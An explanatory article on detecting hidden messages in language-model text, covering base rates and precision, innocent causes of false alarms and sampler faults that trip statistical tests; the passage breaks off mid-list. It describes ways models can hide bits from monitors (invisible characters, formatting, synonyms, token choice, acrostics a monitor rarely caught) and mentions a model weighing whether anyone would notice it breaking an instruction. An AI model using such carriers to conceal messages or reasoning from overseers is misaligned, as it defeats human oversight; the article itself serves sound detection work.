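# False positives and base rates when screening model text for hidden messages

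## What a screen for hidden messages tests, and how its errors are counted

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that observers don't notice it. The content can be text from a language model. Suppose someone asks a model about growing tomatoes and gets the answer "Start the seeds indoors in March, and move the little plants outside once the nights are warm." The model could have written "begin" for "start" and "small" for "little" without changing the advice. If a sender and a reader have agreed that "start" and "little" stand for 0, and "begin" and "small" for 1, the sentence carries two bits, but anyone who doesn't know the code sees only gardening advice.

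The reader of those bits might be another AI agent that receives the answer as part of a shared task, a person or program outside the organisation that runs the model, or the model itself. Many models write out intermediate reasoning (the chain of thought) before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so a model could in principle leave notes in that reasoning for its own later steps. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) uses "steganographic communication" for one model passing information to another, and "steganographic reasoning" for a model passing it to its future self.

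An organisation can screen its transcripts for hidden messages with a program that scores each one and raises an alarm if it looks suspicious. Even if the program is good, most of the alarms may well be false. The reason is arithmetic that depends on a few easily confused definitions.

### Clean text, stego text and carriers

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content, so anyone can recognise encrypted traffic and block it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates steganography with the Prisoners' Problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984. Two prisoners plan an escape through messages that a warden inspects, and the warden punishes them if anything looks odd. A screen on model output does the warden's job. The job is harder when the warden inspects the mail of a whole prison, because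 nearly all of the letters contain no hidden message.

Clean text is model output that carries no hidden message (the steganography literature calls it cover text). Stego text is output that does carry one. The carrier is the feature of the text that holds the bits, and four carriers matter most for screening:

- Invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that take up no width on the page. A reader cannot see them, but a program can look them up.
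- Formatting. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested capitalisation, bold and italic marks, the length of runs of spaces, and line breaks between sentences.
- Synonyms, as in the tomato example.
- Token choice. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with probabilities attached, and hidden bits can steer the draw.

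These carriers hold very different amounts. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tried to hide messages in 160 answers from two small open-weight models. Fifty-two answers had no usable place for a synonym swap, and the other 108 held one to four bits each. Their token-choice scheme stored one bit per token, so a 250-token answer could hold about 250 bits. The carriers also differ in how easy they are to detect. According to Yan and colleagues, edits to an existing text are vulnerable to statistical tests, while some newer token-choice schemes don't change the model's word probabilities at all. Those schemes come close to the formal definitions of secure steganography given by Cachin and later by Hopper and colleagues.

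Careful reading cannot replace a statistical screen. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked models to answer an everyday question while encoding a row of digits in the first letters of their sentences. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the question and the answer but was not told about the code. When each number was a single digit, 97% of the numbers Claude Opus 4.5 hid came through correctly, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the messages.

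### Hidden messages, encoded reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

A model can mislead its reader without sending a hidden message, so a screen's errors can be counted only after the operator has decided which behaviour it should catch. Schulz and colleagues distinguish four behaviours, the first three of which can be illustrated with a running total. In steganographic messaging, the model is given the totals and hides them in, say, the formatting of an answer about something else. In encoded reasoning without concealment, it works out the sum step by step in words that mean nothing to a reader, and the text is visibly strange. In steganographic reasoning, it hides its working inside an innocent-looking answer to an unrelated question, and needs those hidden steps to get the sum right. In an unfaithful chain of thought, the text is readable but does not correspond to the reasoning that produced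 the answer.

Hidden messages and hidden reasoning may not be equally common, because they are not equally hard to learn. When Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked examples, some models never learned steganographic reasoning within the budget. Where models did learn it, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as steganographic messaging. A base rate for hidden messages therefore can't be used as a base rate for hidden reasoning.

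Papers differ on what counts as steganographic reasoning. Encoded reasoning, in the broad sense, is intermediate reasoning in a form that a reader cannot follow, whether or not it looks innocent, and steganographic reasoning is the part that looks innocent. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) defines steganographic reasoning similarly. It requires the text to read as normal, coherent language about something seemingly unrelated, and it excludes text that reuses words in a constructed language. But *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably, and Skaf and colleagues call a chain of thought steganographic that Schulz and colleagues would call only encoded. So a detection rate for "steganographic reasoning" may refer to text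 that any reader would have found suspicious.

Karpov also sets aside some patterns that other authors have labelled steganographic. Dog-whistling is legible text whose tone conveys a sentiment that the monitor misses. Ciphered reasoning gives familiar symbols different meanings, which questioning the model can reveal. Gaslighting is a plausible justification made up after the fact, and it contains no hidden information. A statistical test on word choice would find no hidden message in gaslighting or in what Skaf and colleagues call internalised reasoning, where the model computes silently while it writes and the particular words do not matter.

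If a screen for hidden messages flags a chain of thought that is unfaithful but contains no hidden message, the flag is a false positive, even though the model misled its reader. If the screen passes that text, the result is a true negative. An operator who also wants to find unfaithful or openly illegible reasoning needs another test, with its own error counts.

### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

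For each transcript, the screen chooses between two hypotheses, that the text is clean or that it contains a hidden message (stego). A detector computes a score, for example from how improbable the word choices are, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It can err by raising an alarm on clean text or by missing stego text.

The false-positive rate is the share of clean transcripts that raise an alarm. The detection rate (also called the true-positive rate, or power) is the share of stego transcripts that raise one. The denominator of each rate is a group whose status is already known, so a laboratory can measure both by running the detector on text it believes to be clean and on text in which it has planted messages.

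The operator wants to know the detector's precision, which is the share of alarms that are real. Its denominator is the number of alarms, so a false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of alarms are false. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all screened transcripts that carry a hidden message, which no laboratory test of the detector measures. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate", although it is not the detection rate in the sense used above.

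Many detectors test these hypotheses only indirectly, by measuring how far a text departs from a sample of clean text. A large departure shows that the text is unlike the sample, but not that it holds a message. Anwar and colleagues argue that inferring a message from a departure can fail in both directions, since odd wording may be a harmless by-product of training and stego text may look entirely normal. They also see a circularity in applying this method to reasoning traces, because assembling the clean sample would require already knowing which traces are clean.

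The choice of sample matters even where that problem does not arise. *Leveraging Generative Models for Covert Messaging* (2021) studies hidden messages in GPT-2 text posted among ordinary messages on the social network Mastodon. It criticises earlier work for comparing stego text only with other output of the same model, when an observer on a social network has to tell it apart from ordinary users' posts. For a company screening its own model, however, the clean text is model output. Dimgba and Williams note that a detector's skill at separating human from machine writing does not establish that it can separate a model's encoded answers from its plain ones.

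### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule connects the rates. In words: the number of real alarms is the number of stego transcripts times the detection rate, the number of false alarms is the number of clean transcripts times the false-positive rate, and precision is the real alarms divided by all of them. As a formula:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

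Take 1,000,000 transcripts, and assume for the sake of the arithmetic that 1 in 100,000 carries a hidden message. (Nobody has a measured figure to put there; Schulz and colleagues write that steganographic reasoning, at least, has not yet turned up in a production model.) Let the detector have a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Rounded to whole transcripts, the outcome is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
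|---|---|---|---|
| Stego | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |
| All | 10,009 | 989,991 | 1,000,000 |

Nine of about 10,000 alarms are real. Precision is about 0.09%, or one real message for every 1,100 alarms that somebody has to check.

Leaving the base rate out when estimating a probability is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, who found that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer intrusions, explains the fallacy with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. In a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, as do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill, though most people guess far higher.

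The same rule is often easier to use with odds instead of probabilities. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the text is stego than if it is clean. For an alarm, it is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% over 1%, or 90. The odds after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Starting odds of 1 to 99,999 therefore become about 1 to 1,111, which is the same 0.09% as before. The alarm is real evidence, since it makes a hidden message about 90 times more likely, but the message is still very unlikely because the starting odds were so low. An alarm would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to bring the odds to even.

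The absence of an alarm is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10% over 99%, or about a tenth. An alarm alone doesn't show how far a transcript scored above the threshold. A transcript that scores far above it usually has a higher likelihood ratio than one that barely passes, so two alarms from the same detector may deserve different amounts of attention.

The number of alarms is weak evidence of whether any transcripts contain hidden messages. If none of the million transcripts did, the screen would still raise about 10,000 alarms, and chance alone would move that figure by a hundred or so from one batch to the next (if the transcripts are independent). Nine true alarms would be too few to notice against that variation. *Leveraging Generative Models for Covert Messaging* illustrates this with its strongest detector, which caught 22.1% of hidden messages at a false-positive rate of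 0.1%. Among 10,000 posts with a base rate of 0.1%, the detector would on average flag about 12 posts, two of them correctly, and miss eight hidden messages. The expected number of flagged posts is about 10 whether the base rate is 0.01% or zero.

### Why a balanced test set hides the problem

Researchers usually test detectors on a collection with about as many stego texts as clean ones, because that is an efficient way to compare methods. On such a collection, the detector from the table would classify 94.5% of the texts correctly, and about 99% of its alarms would be real. Its two rates are the same as before, so these results differ only because the proportion of stego texts has changed.

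Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, is still a poor guide when measured on the real mixture of texts. The detector scores 99.0% on that mixture, while a program that never raises an alarm scores 99.999%.

The F1 score, an average (the harmonic mean) of precision and detection rate, has a similar weakness. In the main test collection of Dimgba and Williams, 75% of the texts carried messages. Their detector reached an F1 of 0.893, but they report that flagging every text would have scored 0.857. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 156 of the 312 texts with messages and one of the 104 clean ones, so 156 of its 157 alarms were real. With the same rates and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about one alarm in 1,900 would be real.

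Another common summary, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, does not depend on a single threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more stego text but also more clean text. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, from no alarms to an alarm on every text. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly picked stego text scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

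The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it can be used to compare detectors fairly but not to predict precision. It also weights every false-positive rate equally, although only the lowest rates matter for a screen. On a million mostly clean transcripts, any false-positive rate above 10% means more than about 100,000 false alarms, yet such rates make up nine tenths of the range the AUC averages over.

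Two detectors in *Leveraging Generative Models for Covert Messaging* show how much can happen in the sliver. One was trained on output from the sender's exact model and had an AUC of 0.795. The other lacked that knowledge and had 0.706, which looks like a modest loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% the first caught 22.1% of the messages and the second 7.4%, a threefold difference. (The test set held 1,000 clean posts, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single false alarm, and the figures are rougher than their decimals suggest.)

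A single score can also average over carriers that have little in common. The Dimgba and Williams detector had an overall AUC of 0.904. At the strict threshold, it caught all 104 messages in invisible characters, 51 of 104 in token choice, and one of 104 in synonyms, even though the AUC for synonyms alone was 0.725. It also flagged one of the 104 clean texts. Going by these very small counts, an alarm was as likely on a clean text as on one with a message in its synonyms (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it was no evidence of a message in synonyms.

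## Ordinary text that looks like a code

Clean text often has features that a sender could have put there. Dimgba and Williams built a system to disrupt hidden messages, and it altered 35 of 104 clean answers at the more sensitive of its two settings. An analyst who knows the usual innocent causes can explain many alarms quickly.

A model cannot encode hidden information at a point where spelling, a user's request or a strong habit fixes what it writes. So for any suspicious feature, it helps to check how well an innocent cause predicts where the feature appears, and how much variation that cause leaves unexplained.

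### Invisible characters

Many emoji are made of several emoji joined together. The woman scientist emoji, for example, consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a microscope. A program that searches for zero-width characters will find one in any answer that uses this emoji. Unicode publishes a list of the standard combinations, so the program can ignore joiners that are part of a listed combination.

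Some languages need invisible characters for their spelling. In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighbouring letters of a word from connecting, for instance after the verb prefix *mi-*. Khmer uses the zero-width space to mark breaks between words. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied human translations of the same 1,012 sentences in 40 language varieties. The Persian version contained 1,739 non-joiners, or about 1.7 per sentence. In 22 of the 40 varieties, the text already contained invisible characters of the kind a watermark inserts.

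A rule that raises an alarm on any zero-width character would therefore flag nearly every Persian answer longer than a few sentences. If 1% of a million answers were in Persian, the rule would raise about 10,000 false alarms, as many as the detector in the earlier worked example raised in total. Deleting the characters would stop the alarms but misspell the Persian. A better rule would depend on the language and the character's position. Spelling doesn't explain a non-joiner in the middle of an English word, but the model may have copied it from a document the user pasted in, so the analyst should also search the prompt for it.

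Look-alike letters raise a similar problem. A Cyrillic "a" looks the same as a Latin "a" in most fonts, and a sender can store a bit by substituting one for the other. Unicode's security standard describes a check for words that mix scripts. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, this check flagged no words in unmarked English text at its "highly restrictive" level, which allows Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. A stricter level, which permits only one script at a time, also flags a Latin brand name in a Japanese sentence.

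### The narrow no-break spaces in ChatGPT's answers

A narrow no-break space (Unicode U+202F) is a thin space at which a line cannot break. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were leaving these spaces in long answers. The spaces looked ordinary and survived pasting into Google Docs, and Rumi took them for a watermark. This was plausible at the time. The Language Log post *Watermarking AI output, again* records that OpenAI had said in August 2024 that it had developed a text watermark and was still considering it.

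OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", a side effect of training the models by rewarding good answers. *Unseen Marks*, a commentary by the analyst firm Aragon Research, was sceptical. It argued that the placement looked too systematic to be random, and noted that the older GPT-4o did not produce the spaces.

But a typographic convention would also place no-break spaces systematically. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* noticed that Rumi's examples, such as "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion", were places where a careful typesetter might use one. It keeps the number on the same line as the word that goes with it.

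Typography doesn't explain every case, though. In *GPT-5 (non-reasoning) outputs U+202F (narrow no-break space) instead of normal spaces*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Patrik reported the character in table headers, headings and sometimes ordinary prose. A second user in the thread worked around the problem by telling the model not to use it. A watermark that users could turn off by asking would be odd. The model may instead have learned a typesetting convention in training and applied it too widely. That would fit all of these observations, but the only direct evidence about the cause is OpenAI's own statement.

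An operator with access to the model could test this further by asking the same question many times. The surrounding words should predict where the spaces fall if they come from a habit, but not fully explain how their positions vary if they carry a message. The operator would learn little even from a real watermark, because it marks a text as the model's work, which someone screening that model's own transcripts already knows.

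### Favourite words, dashes and lists

A detector that compares answers with a sample of clean text reacts to any change in how the model writes, and training can change a model's writing a great deal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the source of one habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose for the model accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other answers.

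The Nerdy system prompt's instruction to use playful language accounted for only part of the effect. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's own outputs then went into the training data for later versions. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

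An operator who had collected clean text from GPT-5 and then screened GPT-5.1 would have seen an unexplained rise in a rare word, which is also what an agreed code word would look like. To check, the operator can count the word by model version, system prompt and subject. A habit from training appears among unrelated users as soon as the version changes, whereas a code between one sender and one reader should not change the rate for everyone else. Common words can be mistaken for part of the pattern. OpenAI found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" were tics too, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

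Punctuation and layout vary in the same way, and senders can hide messages in features such as bold marks and line breaks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 made its answers less "bullet-heavy". The rate of long dashes depends on both the model version and the user's settings. ChatGPT used to keep writing them even when users asked it not to, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is quoted in *OpenAI says it's fixed ChatGPT's em dash problem* as saying that it now follows such an instruction. A clean sample therefore needs a date, a model version and a record of the instructions the model was given. It also needs to match the subject and language of the text being screened, since a recipe has more numbered steps than a letter of condolence, and a mismatch can cause far more false alarms for some groups of writers than for others.

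A strong habit also leaves little room for a message. Suppose a model chooses "begin" over "start" 99 times in 100. If it keeps to these proportions, each choice has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even choice, so a sender would need at least twelve such choices to convey one bit. A detector can still find a large departure from its clean sample if that sample comes from a model that uses both words equally.

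Repeated sentence openings can produce apparent acrostics. Karpov's test messages were encoded in the first letters of sentences, but a model that often starts sentences with "The", "This" and "That" will also produce long runs of T. The entries in an alphabetical glossary begin with A, B, C and so on. An analyst who tries enough decoding rules will also find short words in such sequences by chance. An analyst can check whether a suspicious run is just a habit of the model by collecting the first letters from many of its unrelated answers and seeing whether the run is common there.

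### Codes that the prompt asked for

Some text looks like a code because the user asked for one. A birthday poem may spell a name with the first letters of its lines. A teacher may want a puzzle in a simple cipher, and a spy in a role-play may speak in code phrases. A programmer may ask for a small image in base64, a standard way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

Encoded data is especially likely to trigger detectors that look for improbable wording. For example, the Dimgba and Williams detector measures how many tokens fall below a probability threshold that 95% of the tokens in its clean training text exceeded. A serial number or base64 string is hard to predict character by character, so it would raise this measure even in an honest answer. An analyst can decode the string with the standard tool and compare the result with the file or number that the user wanted. Fixed formats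 instead make text more regular than ordinary prose, because a form repeats the same fields in the same order.

Models imitate examples, so a model can write in a code that the user never named. In a test by Schulz and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could hide a given list of values in an answer when the prompt only described the task. After a few examples, it could also reason in an illegible format. These experiments used deliberate instructions, but a prompt may also contain unintended examples, such as a pasted server log full of odd abbreviations. The analyst therefore has to check everything in the model's context, including the system prompt, earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool results.

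When the cause is still unclear, a good test is to rerun the prompt several times without the suspected instruction or example. If the pattern disappears, the prompt probably caused it. If the pattern stays, the analyst can rule out that instruction or example and look at the model's tendencies or possible faults in its sampling software.

A code can be harmful even when a user asked for it. For example, a user might request an acrostic to get a note past someone else's filter. Whether the text counts as clean then depends on the observer, because the user knows about the second message but a person who reads the forwarded poem may not. Operators should decide how to label such cases before measuring error rates.

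The wording of the screen's question can prevent some of these false positives. Schulz and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a monitor to score each answer from 1 to 10 for whether it contained anything that did not serve the main task and seemed to be there for another reason. An acrostic that the user had openly requested would serve the task, but the monitor would need access to the request to recognize this.

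### Strange words in chains of thought

In its chains of thought, o3 uses ordinary English words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "marinade" in places where they make no obvious sense. Anwar and colleagues reproduce one such passage and say it is unclear whether the wording is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a contributor cites a study of scheming in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. GPT-5 has produced stranger passages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows one from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, with fragments such as "Ear illusions" and stray quotation marks where words should be.

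The factor of 60,000 overstates the evidence because it compares o3 with the wrong clean text. The same contributor says that almost all o3 transcripts contain some weirdness. Suppose 95% of clean o3 transcripts contain an odd word, and every transcript with a hidden message does too. The likelihood ratio of an odd word is then 100% over 95%, or about 1.05, so an alarm on it would barely change the odds of a hidden message.

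Some of this text is also readable with a little effort. OpenAI published reasoning in which a model considers whether to use code after being told not to. Its wording includes "parted of conversation" and "inspect vantage", but an analyst can follow the argument without any decoding. The argument is about whether anyone would find out, so it deserves attention.

The most likely innocent cause is again reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person can read the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce example text, which makes its reasoning more like the examples.

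Sullivan and Koller turn this difference into theorems. They measure how far a model has drifted from human language by its divergence (relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence), averaged over prompts:

drift(model) = average over prompts x of D( human text given x ‖ model text given x )

The divergence D is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset puts an upper limit on D, but RLVR does not. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

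These results explain less about "overshadow" than they may seem to. Training can permit drift without causing it. The measure also counts harmless changes, since a model that always wrote the same clear proof would score very high for ignoring everything else that people write. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem about reward can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the reasoning text. They reply that if correct answers followed humanlike but wrong reasoning, the reasoning would still no longer mean what it used to.

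In their experiments, drift was greater under RLVR than under supervised fine-tuning when the task required an ability the model did not already have. Training runs that started from the same model and used the same data also developed different language. A clean sample of reasoning from one run may therefore be a poor guide to reasoning from another.

Training might make strange text more common even if the text contributes nothing. A comment under *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* quotes Meta's paper on its code model CWM, which describes gibberish becoming rarer early in reinforcement learning and sometimes more common later. Some successful attempts had contained gibberish, and the training reinforced it along with the rest of the attempt. Another comment there quotes the paper on DeepSeek's R1, which mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for staying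 in one language, which slightly reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller doubt that the mixing is true drift, since bilingual people switch languages too.

### Whether the strange text does any work

If the odd words contribute nothing to the answer, they can't be encoded reasoning, although they could in principle still carry a message to another reader. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Jose, summarised by Sullivan and Koller, which found that removing the illegible parts of reasoning traces considerably harmed performance. Their summary gives no figures. Removing text also leaves the model with a trace unlike those it saw in training, and this alone may hurt performance. A fair comparison would remove equally long passages of legible text from the same places.

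Tokens without any prior meaning can certainly do useful work when training encourages it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a set of invented tokens to reason with in place of words. The usage of these tokens was uniformly random at first, and after training it followed a curve like the one for words in human languages, with a few very frequent tokens and many rare ones. The researchers then shuffled the tokens, and separately cut the reasoning off after 32 tokens, with these effects on accuracy (in per cent):

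| Reasoning written in | Intact | Shuffled | Cut at 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 92.6 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Invented tokens | 90.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

Shuffling the invented tokens lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, so their order mattered, as it did for words. Accuracy still stayed above 80%, so most of the correct answers did not depend on the order. The experiment shows what a model can learn when its designers supply a private vocabulary, but it does not show that o3 learned one by accident.

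*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models from scratch on problems with formal solution steps that a program could check. Some models learned from correct steps, and others from corrupted steps unrelated to the problem. Both groups solved problems about equally well. Models trained on correct steps sometimes reached correct answers through invalid ones, and further reinforcement learning improved the answers without making the steps more valid. So intermediate text can accompany good answers even when its apparent meaning is irrelevant to them. Readers may be wrong about what "overshadow" does, whether or not they find a meaning in it.

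Schulz and colleagues used two tests that could help with strange words in general. The first compares a model's accuracy with and without the written steps. GPT-5.5 hid its working in the arbitrary choices of a packing puzzle and got 92% of the hidden problems right, against 46% when it had to answer immediately. The second test changes a single value in the trace and checks whether the error carries through to the answer. The equivalent for o3 would be to replace "overshadow" with another word and have the model continue from there, although it isn't obvious which replacement would be wrong when the original word has no known meaning.

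Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a trace helps two similarly capable models, one that may know the code and one that does not. If the trace raises the first model's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the second's by 10, the "steganographic gap" is 20 points. A gap shows that the text is more useful to one model than to the other, but it doesn't show concealment. If separate training runs do develop different language, a model could produce a gap by writing in its own shorthand.

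The case for treating o3's odd words as a code therefore rests on Jose's finding and on how easily models learn to reason illegibly. In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to encode their reasoning almost immediately when the text did not have to look innocent.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the words are a deliberate code. In the study cited in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, they were more common in answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in tests for scheming. If the model used them to hide bad intentions, we would expect them to be more common in the scheming tests, though the result would fit a private shorthand for hard problems. Deliberate coding would also require control over the chain of thought that current models seem to lack. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their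 chains of thought, and that's good* treats this limitation as reassuring for safety.

This evidence makes a shorthand or a useless leftover from training more likely than a deliberate code, and it does not show that a second reader recovers a message from the words. An alarm on "overshadow" alone should count as a false positive in a screen for hidden messages, but in a screen for encoded reasoning it should stay unresolved until someone has tested whether the word affects the answer.

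## Sampling noise and software faults that trigger statistical tests

An operator who has the model can feed an answer back through it and compute how probable each token was when the model wrote it. Tests built on these probabilities can find much smaller irregularities than tests that compare counts of favourite words with those in a sample of clean text. But they test a narrow hypothesis, that the software sampled every token from exactly the probabilities the tester computed. Clean text violates this hypothesis whenever the tester's copy of the model, its settings or the sampling software differs from what the service used.

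### What the model's own probabilities show

For each token, the tester can calculate its probability, its rank among the candidates, and the entropy of the candidates' probabilities, which measures how uncertain the choice was. The randomised probability integral transform (PIT) puts every choice on the same scale, however many candidates there were.

Suppose that after "Start the seeds" the model gives "indoors" a probability of 60%, "inside" 30% and "early" 10%. The tester divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths, so "indoors" covers 0 to 0.6, "inside" covers 0.6 to 0.9, and "early" covers the rest. They then pick a random point inside the segment for the token that the model wrote. If the software sampled the token with these probabilities, the point is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. Over many tokens, about a tenth of the points should then fall in each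 tenth of the line. If a sender's bits made the model write "inside" half of the time, the points would bunch up between 0.6 and 0.9.

Even honest points never spread out perfectly, so the tester needs to know how much unevenness to expect. A z-score measures this by dividing the gap between an observed and an expected count by the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (observed − expected) / √( sum over tokens of p × (1 − p) )

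Here p is the probability that a given token adds to the count, and the expected count is the sum of the p's. Suppose the test counts how often the model picks its most likely token, and that token has a 60% chance at each of 250 positions. An answer with no hidden message then contains 150 such tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.7. An answer with 170 has a z-score of 2.6. About 4,700 in a million answers with no hidden message would score at least that high, and about 30 in a million would score above 4.

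### An honest sampler that failed the test

In *STEALTH*, Fleshman (2026) proposed a scheme for hiding messages that leaves the model's word probabilities almost exactly unchanged, and then tried to detect it. The tester knew the model, the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choices are). Three open-weight models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, wrote comments on news articles. For each model, Fleshman compared 2,000 comments with hidden messages, 2,000 without them drawn with the scheme's own sampling method, and 2,000 without them drawn with torch.multinomial, PyTorch's standard sampling function. Comparing the two sets without hidden messages shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find.

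Fleshman also included a positive control, a cruder scheme (arithmetic coding with only 12 bits of precision) that is known to distort the probabilities. Classifiers that saw only the text detected it poorly. The strongest of the four reached an AUC of 0.585 for Llama, 0.570 for Qwen and 0.515 for Gemma, and the last was indistinguishable from guessing. These tests used only 200 texts per class. The same classifier's AUC stayed within 0.007 of 0.5 on the scheme under test, but this is weak evidence that the scheme is hard to detect, because the classifier could barely detect one with known flaws.

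Detectors that used the model's token probabilities, ranks, entropies and PIT values did better, reaching an AUC of up to 0.67 on the control. They scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the scheme under test. The two honest sets gave scores between 0.48 and 0.54, so an operator without that comparison might have mistaken a score of 0.54 for weak evidence of hidden messages.

The last test looks for a missing tail. Some hiding schemes work with limited numerical precision, so they can never write the model's most improbable tokens. Cao and colleagues devised a test that counts the tokens below some tiny probability and compares the count with what honest sampling predicts. Fleshman ran it on about 880,000 tokens of each honest or STEALTH kind, pooled over the three models. In the z-scores below, a positive number means too few rare tokens and a negative number too many:

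| Text | Below 2⁻¹⁶ (1 in 65,536) | Below 2⁻²⁴ (1 in 17 million) | Below 2⁻³² (1 in 4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden messages, STEALTH | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest, same sampling method | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Honest, torch.multinomial | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Hidden messages, 32-bit arithmetic coding | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Hidden messages, 16-bit arithmetic coding | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Hidden messages, 12-bit arithmetic coding | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

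Only the text without hidden messages had a clear shortage of rare tokens. The 12-bit and 16-bit schemes produced too many rare tokens, and Fleshman caught them only by counting an excess as a detection too. An operator who looked only for a shortage would have flagged text from the standard sampler and missed all the hidden messages.

Chance cannot explain a z-score of 6.4, which a perfect sampler would reach about once in ten billion tries. But a tiny p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the tested hypothesis were true) rules out only that hypothesis. Here the test assumed a perfect sampler, but the software sampled imperfectly.

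The score also depends on how many tokens are expected. Below 2⁻²⁴, Fleshman expected about 74 tokens, so a score of 6.4 means that roughly 19 appeared. Below 2⁻³², an honest sampler should produce fewer than two on average, and a sampler that never produced any would still score only 1.3. The honest sampler's 1.3 in that column is therefore not evidence that it works correctly.

Small counts can also cause false alarms in single transcripts. If 6,000 comments contain 74 rare tokens, the average is about 0.012 per comment. A comment with one rare token has a z-score of about −9, because the formula assumes a bell curve, which doesn't fit such small numbers. About 1.2% of honest comments would contain one, so a screen that flagged any score above 4 or below −4 would flag about 12,000 honest comments per million. Computing the exact chance of one or more rare tokens avoids this mistake.

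### How a sampler loses its rarest tokens

Fleshman blames the shortage on a running total. The software adds up the candidate tokens' probabilities one at a time, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token at which the total passes that number. It stores the total as a 32-bit number (float32), which just below 1 can only change in steps of 2⁻²⁴. Adding a probability much smaller than that step leaves the total unchanged, so that token can't be picked.

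PyTorch's own records suggest that the fault may lie in a different step. The library does have a running-total method, and it has had faults: according to PyTorch's *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior*, the total sometimes failed to increase from one position to the next. But PyTorch's *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial* describes a faster method for drawing a single item, already in use on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and a model writing text draws a single token at a time. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator* explains how this faster method works:

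1. The software draws a random positive number for each candidate token from an exponential distribution. Most of these numbers are around 1, and a few are very close to 0.
2. It divides each token's probability by that token's random number.
3. It picks the token with the largest result.

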